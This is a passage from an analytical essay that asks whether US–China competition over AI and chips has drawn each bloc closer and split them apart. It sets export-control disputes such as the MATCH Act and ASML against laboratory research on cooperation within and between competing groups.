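# Has US–China AI rivalry tightened cooperation within each bloc and blocked it between them? A test of predictions from group experiments

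## The rivalry, the two blocs and the prediction to be tested

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence and to secure the computer chips it runs on. In decades of laboratory experiments, psychologists and economists have often found that people cooperate more with their own group when it is competing against another, and that this extra cooperation tends not to extend to the other group. On a simple reading of these findings, America's allies should now be cooperating more closely with Washington while talks between Washington and Beijing dwindle.

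Events in November 2026 looked like the reverse of the prediction. On November 19, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" on AI (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). A week later, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over an American bill to restrict what the Dutch company ASML may sell to China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

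This is easy to overstate. Trump gave no details of the guardrails and warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Dutch already restrict some of the machines in question. Leaders can make friendly statements at a summit without committing to much, and countries can quarrel loudly over a new bill while much of their older cooperation continues. To interpret the record, we first need some definitions and some knowledge of how chips are made.

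### Cooperation that stops at the edge of the group

Suppose two streets in a town compete for a prize for the best-kept street. Flower beds and swept pavements are a *public good* for each street's residents. A public good is a benefit that every member of a group enjoys, whether or not they helped provide it. A household that enjoys the flowers but leaves the weeding to its neighbors is *free riding*. The prize gives people a reason to weed more and to disapprove of neighbors who don't. It also gives them a reason to lend their mowers to neighbors on their own street but not to people on the other one. Lending in this way is *parochial cooperation*, which benefits one's own group and is withheld from outsiders.

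A drain might also run under both streets and flood both when it blocks. Everyone would gain from clearing it, but residents who have spent the summer trying to beat each other may never do so. In the AI rivalry, the flower beds correspond to things like a shared allied policy on chip exports, or a Chinese chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. The drain corresponds to the risks of advanced AI that neither country can contain alone.

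### Why chips matter, and who makes them

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, and the model needs more each time somebody uses it. Specialized chips perform many of these calculations at once, so a developer with more chips can train a larger model, run more experiments or serve more users. A developer with fewer can make up some of the difference with cleverer methods, but a rival can usually copy those methods and still have more chips. This is why the United States has a policy of denying China computing power, which Park (2026) describes in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*. Park's main point is that the policy is difficult to carry out because no single country makes everything an advanced AI chip requires.

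| Step | Main suppliers in the American bloc | Chinese firms at the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei |
| Fabricating them | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, Hua Hong |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | ChangXin Memory, Yangtze Memory |
| Printing the patterns (lithography) | ASML (Netherlands), with Nikon and Canon (Japan) in older tools | Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment |
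| Other chipmaking tools | Tokyo Electron (Japan); Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States) | Naura, AMEC |

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factories, so TSMC makes them. Each processor sits beside stacks of fast memory, mostly Korean, because it would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. TSMC and the memory makers depend on the toolmakers. ASML's machines print the circuit patterns, while Tokyo Electron and the three American firms supply much of the equipment that coats the silicon, lays down thin films, etches the patterns into them and checks the result.

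The American government can therefore act largely alone to stop Nvidia's best chips from reaching China. Stopping China from making its own is harder, because some of the necessary tools come from the Netherlands and Japan.

Most of the argument is over lithography machines, which project a shrunken image of a master pattern onto a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating. The shorter the wavelength of the light, the finer the lines they can draw. *DUV tools* use deep ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometers in the better models. The more advanced *EUV tools* use extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometers. Only ASML sells EUV tools, and it has never shipped one to China, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

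DUV is less clear-cut. The best DUV tools, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image, and a factory can expose the same layer several times with shifted patterns. This "multi-patterning" is slow and spoils more chips, but it produces finer features than a single exposure can. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, an article in favor of tighter allied rules, describes Chinese firms doing this with older immersion machines that they stockpiled while the Dutch rules lagged behind an agreement with Washington. A ban on EUV alone therefore leaves a workaround, and the allies have ended up arguing about DUV.

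### How one government stops another country's sale

An *export control* is a rule that forbids a sale abroad or requires a government license for it. In practice, a license requirement can amount to a ban. In the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the bill the Dutch are fighting, the strictest category is "countrywide controls", which consists of license requirements "with a policy of denying any such license". The category covers servicing as well as sales. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a government can degrade equipment the buyer already owns by blocking repairs.

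Governments normally control exports from their own territory. Under an *extraterritorial rule*, one country controls sales by firms in another, usually because the product contains or depends on the first country's technology. The main American example is the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Under this rule, the American government claims authority over products that foreign manufacturers make using American software, parts or know-how, even if those products never enter the United States.

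The reach of such a claim depends on how it is drafted. The items the Senate text could cover include any foreign product with more than zero percent American content, and any product containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, software or equipment. Together, these two tests would probably cover almost any complicated machine.

The bill's supporters want such reach to prevent *backfilling*, or selling a buyer what another country's controls have denied it. If Applied Materials may not sell an etching machine to a Chinese factory and Tokyo Electron sells it a comparable one, the factory has its machine, the American company has lost the order, and American security is no better off. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, his office's announcement of the House version, complains that American restrictions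 on tools are stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last".

### Why denial is a public good, and for whom

If lacking a tool slows China's progress, every country that worries about Chinese military power benefits, including those whose companies gave up nothing. But only the country that stopped selling the tool loses sales. In an invented example with three toolmaking countries, each one that stops selling gives each of the three a security benefit worth 4 and loses sales worth 6.

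- If all three stop, each gets 12 in security and loses 6, which leaves 6.
- If two stop and one keeps selling, the seller gets 8 and loses nothing, while the other two are left with 2 each.
- If all three keep selling, nobody gains or loses anything.

All three countries are better off if they all stop selling than if they all continue. Yet each does better for itself by selling, whatever the other two do. Backfilling strengthens that incentive, because a country that keeps selling also gains the customers the others turned away. Serving those customers undoes part of the security that the others gave up sales to gain.

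The real sums at stake are large. Quell reports that ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from the nearly one third that Stanciuc gives for 2025. ASML's total sales were €11.7 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Quell, so a fifth would be roughly €2.3 billion a quarter. When Japan's government agreed in 2023 to restrict key chipmaking tools, some policymakers and industry leaders feared that this would provoke Beijing and hurt firms that rely heavily on Chinese customers, Park recounts. Firms also risk retaliation. Just Security describes Chinese regulations of April 2026 that let the authorities forbid foreign companies operating in China to comply with extraterritorial rules that China considers unjustified, so ASML could be unable to obey one government without breaking the other's law.

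All this assumes that the allies agree on what denial is worth, and they may not. The Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes the target as "chokepoint" tools that adversaries cannot build themselves. Sjoerdsma objects that the bill also covers technology that cannot make AI chips at all, according to *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. Dassen has an obvious interest, but the argument could still be right, and denial would then be worth less. If the 4 in the example above were a 1, all three countries would lose by stopping together. An ally that declined to join in that case wouldn't be free riding, because it wouldn't want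 the result the others were working toward.

Allies might, however, gain more than shared security from joining the restrictions. Just Security points out that common rules would spare chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan from competing with Chinese buyers for ASML's DUV machines, and would put American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers under the same restrictions. Whether or not an ally would gain, its refusal to restrict sales is weak evidence of free riding until we know what its government thinks the restriction would achieve.

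China's own public good is a supply of chips and tools that foreign governments cannot withhold. A Chinese factory that buys an inferior domestic machine loses chips and time, but the toolmaker learns from its use and later customers get a better product. A company that passes up a better American chip makes a similar sacrifice. AsiaOne reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy under license, because it was building its own supply. The buyers may have held back willingly or on instructions from above.

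### The two predictions

The *within-bloc prediction* is that stronger rivalry raises voluntary cooperation inside each bloc. The *cross-bloc prediction* is that stronger rivalry lowers cooperation between the blocs, including on AI safety.

Either part of the prediction could hold without the other. Both parts are about change, so low cooperation between the blocs is weak evidence if it was just as low before the rivalry grew.

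The first prediction is about voluntary cooperation, and the Cold War shows why that condition matters. The United States and 16 allies then ran a committee, CoCom, which kept arms and sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. Membership was voluntary and informal, but a 1951 American law, the Battle Act, threatened to end all military, economic and financial aid to countries that let controlled goods through. An ally might stop selling because it shares the goal, which is cooperation in the sense the prediction needs, or because it would otherwise lose its aid or its supply of American parts. Its behavior may be the same in both cases, but in the second we learn very little about what rivalry does to cooperation.

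### Who belongs to each bloc

The American bloc here means the United States and the allies whose firms supply chips and chipmaking tools, chiefly the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Membership depends more on supply than on treaties. Taiwan has no formal defense treaty with the United States, and the MATCH Act's term "allied supplier country" covers any country that makes the relevant equipment and is not on an American list of adversaries. The Chinese bloc means China with its firms, ministries and local governments.

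Neither side is a single actor. Bessent spoke of differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, then played them down. Park describes an earlier disagreement within the administration over whether Nvidia should keep selling China the H20, a chip designed for that market. Congress is also considering a bill that would compel the Commerce Department to act. An ally that wants to follow US policy therefore has to guess which position will last.

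The allies also form groups of their own. On December 4 the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a letter of protest to Congress and spoke of solidarity from several European countries, as Nieuws.nl reported in *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). This is a failure of cooperation within the American bloc, but it also looks rather like European countries uniting against an outsider, the United States.

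On the Chinese side, the five companies that the Senate bill singles out include two contract chipmakers, SMIC and Hua Hong, which have their own customers and interests. The AI developers also act separately, even on safety. Thorbecke reports that, with recent models, several took different steps: Tencent published an 81-page safety document with outside evaluations, Moonshot cut back its model's hacking abilities, and Alibaba kept its most powerful version closed. Meanwhile, officials in Beijing were still planning the legislation that would cover them all.

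## What experiments show about cooperation inside competing groups

The within-bloc prediction rests on experiments in which researchers pay people to play a game where each player can help the group at some personal cost. The researchers set some of the groups against each other, and people in those groups usually help more. Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, cite ten such studies and flag only one as an exception, Silva and Mace's fieldwork around sectarian riots in Northern Ireland. Yet Jordan and colleagues also argue that rivalry isn't what makes people give. Both could be true because of how the games pay players.

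### A public goods game in numbers

Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide privately how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot is worth 0.4 to every player, including the one who put it there. A token that a player keeps is worth 1 to that player only.

A contributed token therefore produces 1.6 in total but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, who ends up 0.6 worse off.

- If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player gets 32.
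- If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20.
- If three contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the three get 24 each and the fourth gets 44.

This is the same dilemma that the three toolmaking countries faced in the earlier example.

Real players typically contribute a moderate amount at first, then give less and less as the rounds go by. The usual explanation is that most people will contribute as long as others do, but they react more strongly to being let down than to letting others down.

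### What a contest adds to the payoffs

If this group is paired with another and whichever contributes more is rewarded, the net return on a contributed token changes from −0.6 to *t* − 0.6, where *t* is the amount the contest adds, on average, to the contributor's own payoff per token. If *t* is 0.2, the player still loses 0.4 on each token contributed. At 0.6 the player breaks even, and above 0.6 even a player who cares only about money should contribute all 20 tokens.

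The rules of the contest determine *t*. Suppose the losing group has to pay the winning group 2.4 tokens for every token of difference between their pots, and the four members of each group split the gain or loss equally. One more token in the pot is then worth an extra 0.6 to each member, so *t* is 0.6. With a fixed prize, *t* depends on how close the contest is. If the prize is worth 10 to each member and one more token raises the chance of winning by two percentage points, *t* is 0.2. If the outcome is already certain, *t* is zero, however large the prize.

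Some of the extra giving in laboratory contests may occur without any group feeling, because the contest raises the return on giving.

In *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (Puurtinen and Mappes, 2008), 192 students in Finland played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each, for ten rounds of an ordinary public goods game and ten rounds of the same game with a contest between groups. In the ordinary game, each contributed token cost its owner 0.5. In the contest, the group that contributed less paid the other group twice the difference. Puurtinen and Mappes chose these numbers so that the contest added exactly 0.5 per token to each member's payoff, which brought the private cost of contributing to zero.

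With the contest, average earnings over ten rounds rose from 251 tokens to 333. Since the experimenters doubled contributions to the pot, these figures imply that players contributed about 5 of their 20 tokens per round without the contest and about 13 with it. Contributions stayed nearly steady in the contest but fell in the ordinary game.

This is one of the largest effects in the literature, and it comes from a game in which giving was free. A selfish player had no reason either to give or to hold back, so a mild preference for helping one's own group would be enough to produce the result. Players may also have had stronger motives, since they reported more anger at teammates who gave less than they did, by 14 points on a 100-point scale, and slightly more guilt about earning more than their teammates. Nobody could act on that anger, because the players were anonymous and the groups changed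 every round. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the rise in giving came from these feelings and how much from the lower cost of giving.

Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport (2006) also embedded a public goods game in a contest and found less free riding. Jordan and colleagues count this experiment among those that leave the same question open.

### Rivalry when giving still costs the giver

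A contest in which *t* is zero can isolate group feeling. Bornstein and Ben-Yossef staged one in 1994 with 90 male students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Experimentvorstellung*, a German university presentation of the study by Dengler and Mahl, describes the rules. Two teams of three played each other, and each player could keep five shekels or contribute them. A contribution paid three shekels to every member of the contributor's team and took three from every member of the other team. The contributor gave up five shekels and got three back, and so lost two whatever anyone else did. Other students played single-group versions with the same private loss but no opposing team.

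Students in the contest were about twice as likely to contribute. They had no private reason to do so, and collectively it was a waste. If all six players contributed, the teams' efforts canceled out and everyone went home with nine shekels, compared with 14 if they had all kept their money.

If that finding were solid, it would settle a good deal. The attempts to repeat it have gone both ways.

Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, ran a version online with teams of six. In a pilot with 87 people, 38% and 36% contributed in two single-group games and 70% in the contest, very close to the original result. In their main experiment, with 122 people, players could afterwards pay to reduce their teammates' earnings. The rates were 40% and 43% in the single groups and 53% in the contest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The option to punish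 might have changed how people played, though it barely moved the single-group rates. With about 40 people in each condition, chance may also have raised the 70% somewhat or lowered the 53%.

In the main experiment, players in the contest spent an average of €0.39 on punishing teammates who hadn't contributed, compared with €0.17 in the single groups. Rivalry may therefore make people more willing to pay to enforce cooperation on their own side, even where it does little to make them contribute unprompted.

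The larger challenge comes from Weisel and Zultan's *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, in which 444 people in Germany played in teams of three. When Weisel and Zultan presented the payoffs as a comparison between the two teams, as Bornstein and Ben-Yossef had, 38.3% contributed in the single-group game and 41.7% in the contest, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. They then changed only the wording of the instructions, not the money at stake, to describe how each contribution would affect each individual on either side. With this wording, the contest reduced contributions from 41.7% to 22.2%.

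Weisel and Zultan conclude that people help their group when they think it is under threat and look after themselves when they think they are personally under threat. This fits their results from sessions in which only one team could harm the other. With the team comparison in view, 60.4% of the team exposed to harm contributed, compared with 37.5% of the safe team. Exposure to harm seems to have mattered more than the chance to beat someone.

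They suggest that they failed to reproduce the original doubling because the 1990s Jerusalem sample may have contained more highly public-spirited people. The most public-spirited players in their own sample did give more in the contest. But nobody measured public-spiritedness in Jerusalem, so the explanation is a guess made after the fact. The safer reading is that when a contest doesn't change the giver's own payoff, its effect ranges from large to nothing, and depends on details as slight as the wording of the instructions.

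### Contests with no prize

Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, removed the prize altogether. They put 216 German students into fixed groups for 20 rounds. After each round, some groups learned only their own average contribution, while others also learned the average of a second group, whose choices couldn't affect their earnings. Learning the second group's average raised contributions by about 40%.

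One pair of conditions used the payoffs from the worked example, with four players and a return of 0.4, but players had 12 tokens each instead of 20. Average contributions rose from 2.73 tokens to 4.07, or from roughly 23% of the endowment to 34%. With three players and a return of 0.7, they rose from 33% to 46%. In both comparisons, the amount a player lost by contributing a token stayed the same, so the first explanation, that contests raise contributions by reducing that loss, can't account for the increases.

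Böhm and Rockenbach also measured how players who saw both averages adjusted their contributions from round to round. Someone who had given one token more than their teammates cut the next contribution by about 0.67 tokens, while someone who had given one token less raised it by only 0.42. This imbalance normally lowers a group's contributions over time. Comparison with the other group counteracted it, because players responded more strongly to being behind than to being ahead. When their group trailed by a token, they gave about 0.28 more in the next round, and when it led by a token, they gave 0.15 less. Cárdenas and Mantilla (2015), in *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance*, also found that low-ranked groups tended to raise their contributions, and that the reaction was stronger once the ranking affected players' pay.

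A more recent paper, *Unity Through Rivalry* by Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen, studied cooperation within pairs. In Nice, 94 people played a repeated game in which both partners chose whether to cooperate. After every round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another. Half the participants were also told that their pair was competing with another pair and that winning would earn them nothing. In the games' opening rounds, 54.9% of the competing players cooperated, compared with 38.7% of the rest. Averaged over all rounds, however, the rates were 36.2% and 31.4%, which isn't a significant difference. The experiment had only three sessions per condition, and people within a session kept meeting each other, so the results provide less independent evidence than 94 unconnected participants would.

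### Does it have to be a rival?

In all of these experiments, the competing groups had both an opponent and a target, which was to contribute more than that opponent, while the other groups had neither. People might work just as hard toward a target that didn't come from a rival group.

Jordan and colleagues tested this on 2,828 people recruited online. Each participant joined a group of ten, received 30 units, worth a cent each, and made a single decision about how much to contribute. The experimenters doubled the pot and shared it equally. They compared four situations:

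- In the control condition there was only the ordinary game.
- In the competition, two groups faced each other, and each member of the group that gave more won an extra 10 units.
- In the "social threshold" condition, members won the same prize if they beat the total of an earlier group, which lost nothing as a result.
- In the "non-social threshold" condition, they won it by beating a randomly chosen number, with no other group involved.

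The average share of the 30 units that people contributed was as follows.

| | Control | Competition | Earlier group's total | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 52% | 65% | 70% | – |
| Study 2 | 54% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| Study 3 | 59% | 74% | 69% | 72% |
| Study 4 | 58% | 71% | 72% | 72% |

Competition raised contributions by 13 to 18 percentage points in every study. Contributions rose just as much when groups had to beat a random number instead of another group. In the third study, the experimenters told the control group that groups typically gave 200 of their 300 units, to check whether merely having a figure in mind explained the increase. The control group still contributed less. In the fourth study, the experimenters replaced the money with a title, "gold-star contributor", and the pattern was the same.

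The failure to find a difference is unlikely to be due to a small sample. With the four studies pooled, Jordan and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect of competition as small as five percentage points. Their statistical comparison favored "no difference" by about 18 to 1. Participants also noticed the rivalry, since competition was the only condition that lowered their regard for people outside the group.

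So I think we have to accept that, in this kind of contest, people gave more because their group had a goal, whether or not reaching it meant defeating anyone.

 

Their explanation of why a target works is less well supported. They suggest that contributing can be self-interested when it might win a prize. But in their game a contributed unit returned only 0.2 to its owner, so giving 15 units cost 12, more than the prize of 10. A purely selfish player should never have given more than 10 of the 30 units, even if certain that those units would win. The average in the competition was around 21. Most of the giving must therefore have come from something besides private gain, and the gold-star result supports this. People seem to like reaching a goal with their group, and a rival is one convenient way to provide one.

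It is also unclear how far the result extends to conflicts in which one side can hurt the other. The losers in Jordan and colleagues' contest missed a bonus but kept everything they already had. In the Jerusalem game, opponents could take money away, and payoffs rose steadily with each contribution rather than at a threshold. Jordan and colleagues' possible answer is that people treat coming out ahead as a prize in itself, even when nobody offers one. That could also explain Böhm and Rockenbach's result, because they had no condition in which a group compared itself with a number rather than another group. But this explanation is hard to refute because it counts any sense of winning as a threshold.

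*The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance* (Bornstein and Erev, 1994) takes the older, opposing view. It reviewed three experiments and concluded that the effect comes at least partly from motivation and not only from the structure of the payoffs. Jordan and colleagues' results are compatible with that if the motivation is a wish to succeed as a group, but they found no sign that having an opponent adds to it. A threat might still do so, as Weisel and Zultan's exposed teams suggest, though their results also show the effect reversing when people feel threatened as individuals.

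### When the lowest contribution decides

In the games described so far, one member's generosity can make up for another's stinginess. That isn't true of a *weakest-link good*, a public good whose level depends only on the smallest contribution. A dike protects a village only up to the height of its lowest stretch, and one willing seller can make an embargo fail.

Economists study such goods with the minimum-effort game. In a simple version, four players each choose an effort from 1 to 7, and each earns twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own effort. Each player earns 7 if all four choose 7, but only 1 if all four choose 1. If three choose 7 and the fourth chooses 1, the three each lose 5 and the fourth earns 1.

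Players gain nothing by free riding here, since a player who expects the others to choose 7 does best by choosing 7 as well. The difficulty is trust, because high effort leaves a player worse off than low effort if even one other person holds back. Once a group has settled on low effort, nobody has a reason to be the first to raise theirs.

Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002) added competition between groups to this game and found that it moved players toward the higher, better-paid efforts. This gives some support to the within-bloc prediction, but other experimenters have also improved coordination by making the groups smaller, letting players choose one after another, or letting them talk first. These three changes make it easier for players to believe that the others will do their part.

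Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, compared contests that differed in how group members' efforts combined. Each group had one strong player, who valued the prize more, and two weak ones. The weak players left most of the work to the strong one when only the group's highest effort counted, but there was almost no free riding when only the lowest counted. This suggests that members of a competing group contribute more reliably when any one member's low effort can hold back the whole group. The experiment doesn't measure what rivalry adds, because all the groups were competing.

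### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

For contests over a modest prize, the best estimate of the increase in giving is Jordan and colleagues' 13 to 18 percentage points, because their sample is by far the largest and they repeated the result four times. Böhm and Rockenbach found that comparing groups without a prize added 11 to 13 points. Puurtinen and Mappes's rise of about 40 points came from a game in which giving no longer cost people anything. These are useful gains, but people in Jordan and colleagues' studies already gave more than half of their money with no contest.

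Single-decision experiments can't show whether the gain lasts. Bornstein, Winter and Goren (1996), in *Experimental study of repeated team-games*, had people play the Jerusalem game for 40 rounds. The competing teams cooperated more than single groups at first, but contributions then fell and the difference disappeared, probably because players learned that contributing always lost them money.

*The Effect of Repeated Play in the IPG and IPD Team Games* (Bornstein, Erev and Goren, 1994) compares the intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD) with the intergroup public goods game (IPG). In the IPG, the team with more contributors wins a prize, so a single contribution can decide the outcome. People were twice as likely to contribute in the IPG as in the IPD. Both games involved rivalry, so the difference must come from the payoffs.

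Communication within teams can keep contributions up for longer. In *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, Goren and Bornstein had 120 students play 60 rounds of the costly version. Contributions averaged 25% when teammates couldn't talk and 63% when they could. The average fell over time in both conditions, but outcomes varied widely among the teams that talked. In three of the ten sessions with communication, both teams ended up near full contribution. In four, both teams stopped contributing, in effect reaching a truce that left everyone richer. Low contributions within a group can therefore indicate peace with the other group as well as free riding.

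In two of the experiments, the effect did not fade. Böhm and Rockenbach's three-person groups, which had the higher return on contributions, gave as much in the last ten rounds as in the first ten when they could see another group's average. In Stringhi and colleagues' tournament, the gap between competing players and the others widened with experience. By the final quarter of play, 57.4% of competing players opened with cooperation, against 35.7% of the others. Players kept the same partner for several rounds, so cooperating could be in a player's own interest, because a partner who had been let down could stop cooperating too. Many of the competing players adopted the strategy of cooperating until their partner failed to, and then never again.

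Cooperation thus fell with experience in the Jerusalem game, where contributing was always a private loss, and rose in Nice, where partners could reward each other for continuing to cooperate. Rivalry can get people to start cooperating, but it is much less reliable at keeping them cooperating when each would do better to stop.

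## What experiments show about cooperation between rival groups

People can favor their own group without becoming less willing to cooperate with another. Someone who gives a teammate ten dollars and an outsider five may keep giving the outsider five, however fierce the competition between their groups becomes. If rivalry reduces cooperation between blocs, as predicted, the outsider should receive less as competition grows. Most experiments measure the gap between what insiders and outsiders receive, and only a few vary how hostile the groups are, so this prediction has less direct support than the number of studies suggests.

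### How large the gap is

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled 212 experiments on how people treat insiders and outsiders. On average, people were more generous to insiders by 0.32 standard deviations, a gap known as Cohen's *d*. The standard deviation measures how much individual choices vary. If choices follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person dealing with an insider will be more generous than one dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favoritism.

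The gap was wider in games where each player's earnings depended on what the other did (0.42) than in games where one person divided money (0.19). It was also wider when both players knew each other's group than when only one did, and when they chose at the same time rather than in turn. These results suggest that people favor insiders largely because they expect insiders to cooperate in return. A player who moves second has already seen what the partner did, so has less need to guess from the partner's group.

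Balliet and colleagues also found that the gap comes from generosity toward insiders rather than hostility toward outsiders. People generally treat members of another group about the same as strangers whose group they don't know.

Nationality produces a similar gap. Romano, Sutter and colleagues ran an online experiment with 18,411 people in December 2018 (*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, 2021). For each decision, participants had ten units, each worth two and a half minutes of the average wage in their country. They could give any number to a partner, who would receive double and had the same choice. Each participant made 12 decisions, each with a different partner. Four partners were compatriots, four came from a named foreign country and four were of unstated nationality.

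People gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, significantly so in 39. The average *d* was 0.22. For the countries in the two blocs, it was 0.38 in China, 0.29 in the Netherlands, 0.28 in South Korea, 0.23 in the United States, 0.22 in Taiwan and 0.16 in Japan. These differences are small compared with those between individuals within a country, and they are imprecise because most countries had only about 400 participants. Neither the rule of law nor cultural distance between countries predicted them.

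Most participants made hypothetical choices, but Romano and colleagues paid a random share of people in Brazil, India and Poland for their decisions and found the same amount of favoritism. A larger limitation for the cross-bloc prediction is that the researchers never described a foreign partner as a rival, so the experiment shows how much people favor compatriots when nothing in particular is at stake between their countries. Participants gave away 41% of their units on average, so foreigners received a substantial amount.

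### Helping one's own without hurting the others

In the Jerusalem game described earlier, each contribution helped the player's own team and took money from the other team, and a contributor might have wanted either result. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) separated the two motives in *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation* by adding a second pool, which helped the contributor's team just as much but did not affect the other team. The only reason to choose the original pool was then to hurt the other team.

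People rarely chose to harm the other group when they could help their own without doing so. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, found that contributions to the harmful pool were about 30% when it was the only option and about 6% when the harmless pool was also available. Total contributions in this experiment and a later repeated version were between 35% and 55%, so most went to the harmless pool. Players in the later experiment showed the same preference even after rounds in which they could help their team only by hurting the other. De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues (2022), in *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict*, count more than 20 experiments with this game in the United States, Europe and the Middle East. People consistently helped their own group, but spent less on harming the other, and that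 amount varied more.

None of these players could help both groups at once. *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups* (Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments, mostly with students in Amsterdam, that added this option. In the first two, each player belonged to a group of four and had ten units to divide. One unit was worth the following amounts:

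| Use of the unit | Each member of own group | Each member of other group |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | €1 for the owner only | 0 |
| Own-group pool, harmless version | €0.50 | 0 |
| Own-group pool, harmful version | €0.50 | −€0.25 |
| Shared pool | €0.25 | €0.25 |

Each player could contribute to a shared pool and to one of two own-group pools, either the harmless one or the harmful one. In both experiments, about 65% of players put more into their own group's pool than into the shared one, and fewer than 20% did the reverse. The average contribution to the own-group pool was 3.7 units when it was harmless and 2.8 when it was harmful in the first experiment (101 players), and 3.6 and 2.7 in the second (174 players).

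Aaldering and colleagues first asked participants to choose between hypothetical ways of splitting points with a stranger, and classed those who mostly chose equal splits as prosocial. Prosocial participants contributed less when the own-group pool was harmful, by roughly two units in the first experiment and one and a half in the second. The more self-interested participants contributed the same amount whether or not the pool was harmful.

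In the third experiment, 169 people chose among all the pools at once. Of these, 71% gave more to the harmless own-group pool than to the harmful one, and only 8% did the opposite. Even the less prosocial players now tended to avoid doing harm, perhaps because they could do so without giving up any benefit to their own group.

But people who avoid harming a rival group don't necessarily cooperate with it. For some players in this experiment, Aaldering and colleagues raised the shared pool's return from €0.25 to €0.40 a person. A euro in the shared pool then produced €3.20 across both groups, compared with €2 from the own-group pool. Moving that euro from the own-group pool to the shared pool would have cost the player's own group 40 cents in total and given the other group €1.60. The higher return did not change how much players put into the harmless own-group pool. Most seem to have followed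 a rule like "look after your own and don't hurt anyone", without adding up what everyone would gain.

### Rivals with a history

Those groups had names like Team Triangle and had no reason to dislike each other. Weisel and Böhm recruited real rivals and varied the hostility between groups while keeping the payoffs the same, so their work is the closest thing to a direct test of the cross-bloc prediction.

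In one experiment, 395 fans of four German football clubs each joined two others from the same club. They faced three fans of that club, of a club with no special rivalry, or of a historic rival, as when Borussia Dortmund met Schalke. When fans could choose between harmless and harmful ways of helping their team, 23% chose a harmful one, well above the 4–6% in artificial groups. Yet fans facing a historic rival were no more likely to choose harm than fans facing supporters of their own club.

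Other fans played a version in which nobody could do harm. They could help only their own team or, at no extra cost, help it by the same amount and also help the opponents. Overall, 35% helped only their own team, but 60% did so when the opponents were a historic rival.

Among 1,550 students who supported mainstream German political parties, greater hostility between those parties also made students more likely to withhold help but not to do harm. They were harsher toward supporters of the NPD, a far-right party they saw as morally opposed to them. In that case, about half of contributors chose the harmful pool when it was available, and 85% withheld help that would have cost them nothing.

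Rivalry lowered cooperation between groups here, mainly by making people less willing to help. There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Only six of the football fans received money for their decisions, and fans who answer a survey on a club's message board are probably more committed than most. Fans also lost nothing by refusing to help Schalke, whereas people who refuse to clear a drain they share with their rivals will flood their own street.

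### When outsiders can return a favor

Cooperation between groups usually involves more than one decision, and what one side does depends on how it expects the other to respond. In *Super-additive cooperation* (2024), Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues studied such responses among the Ngenika and Perepka peoples in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. One player could send money to another, and the experimenters doubled it. The second player decided how much to send back for each amount the first might send, and the experimenters doubled that too.

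First players sent much more to members of their own group than to outsiders. Second players gave more to anyone who had given them more, but they tended to return somewhat more than an insider had sent and less than an outsider had sent, counting both amounts before the doubling. If partners kept behaving this way over repeated exchanges, an opening gift of 2 between insiders might grow to 3 and then 4, while a gift of 4 between outsiders might shrink to 3 and then 2. This is a projection, because each pair in the experiment had only one exchange.

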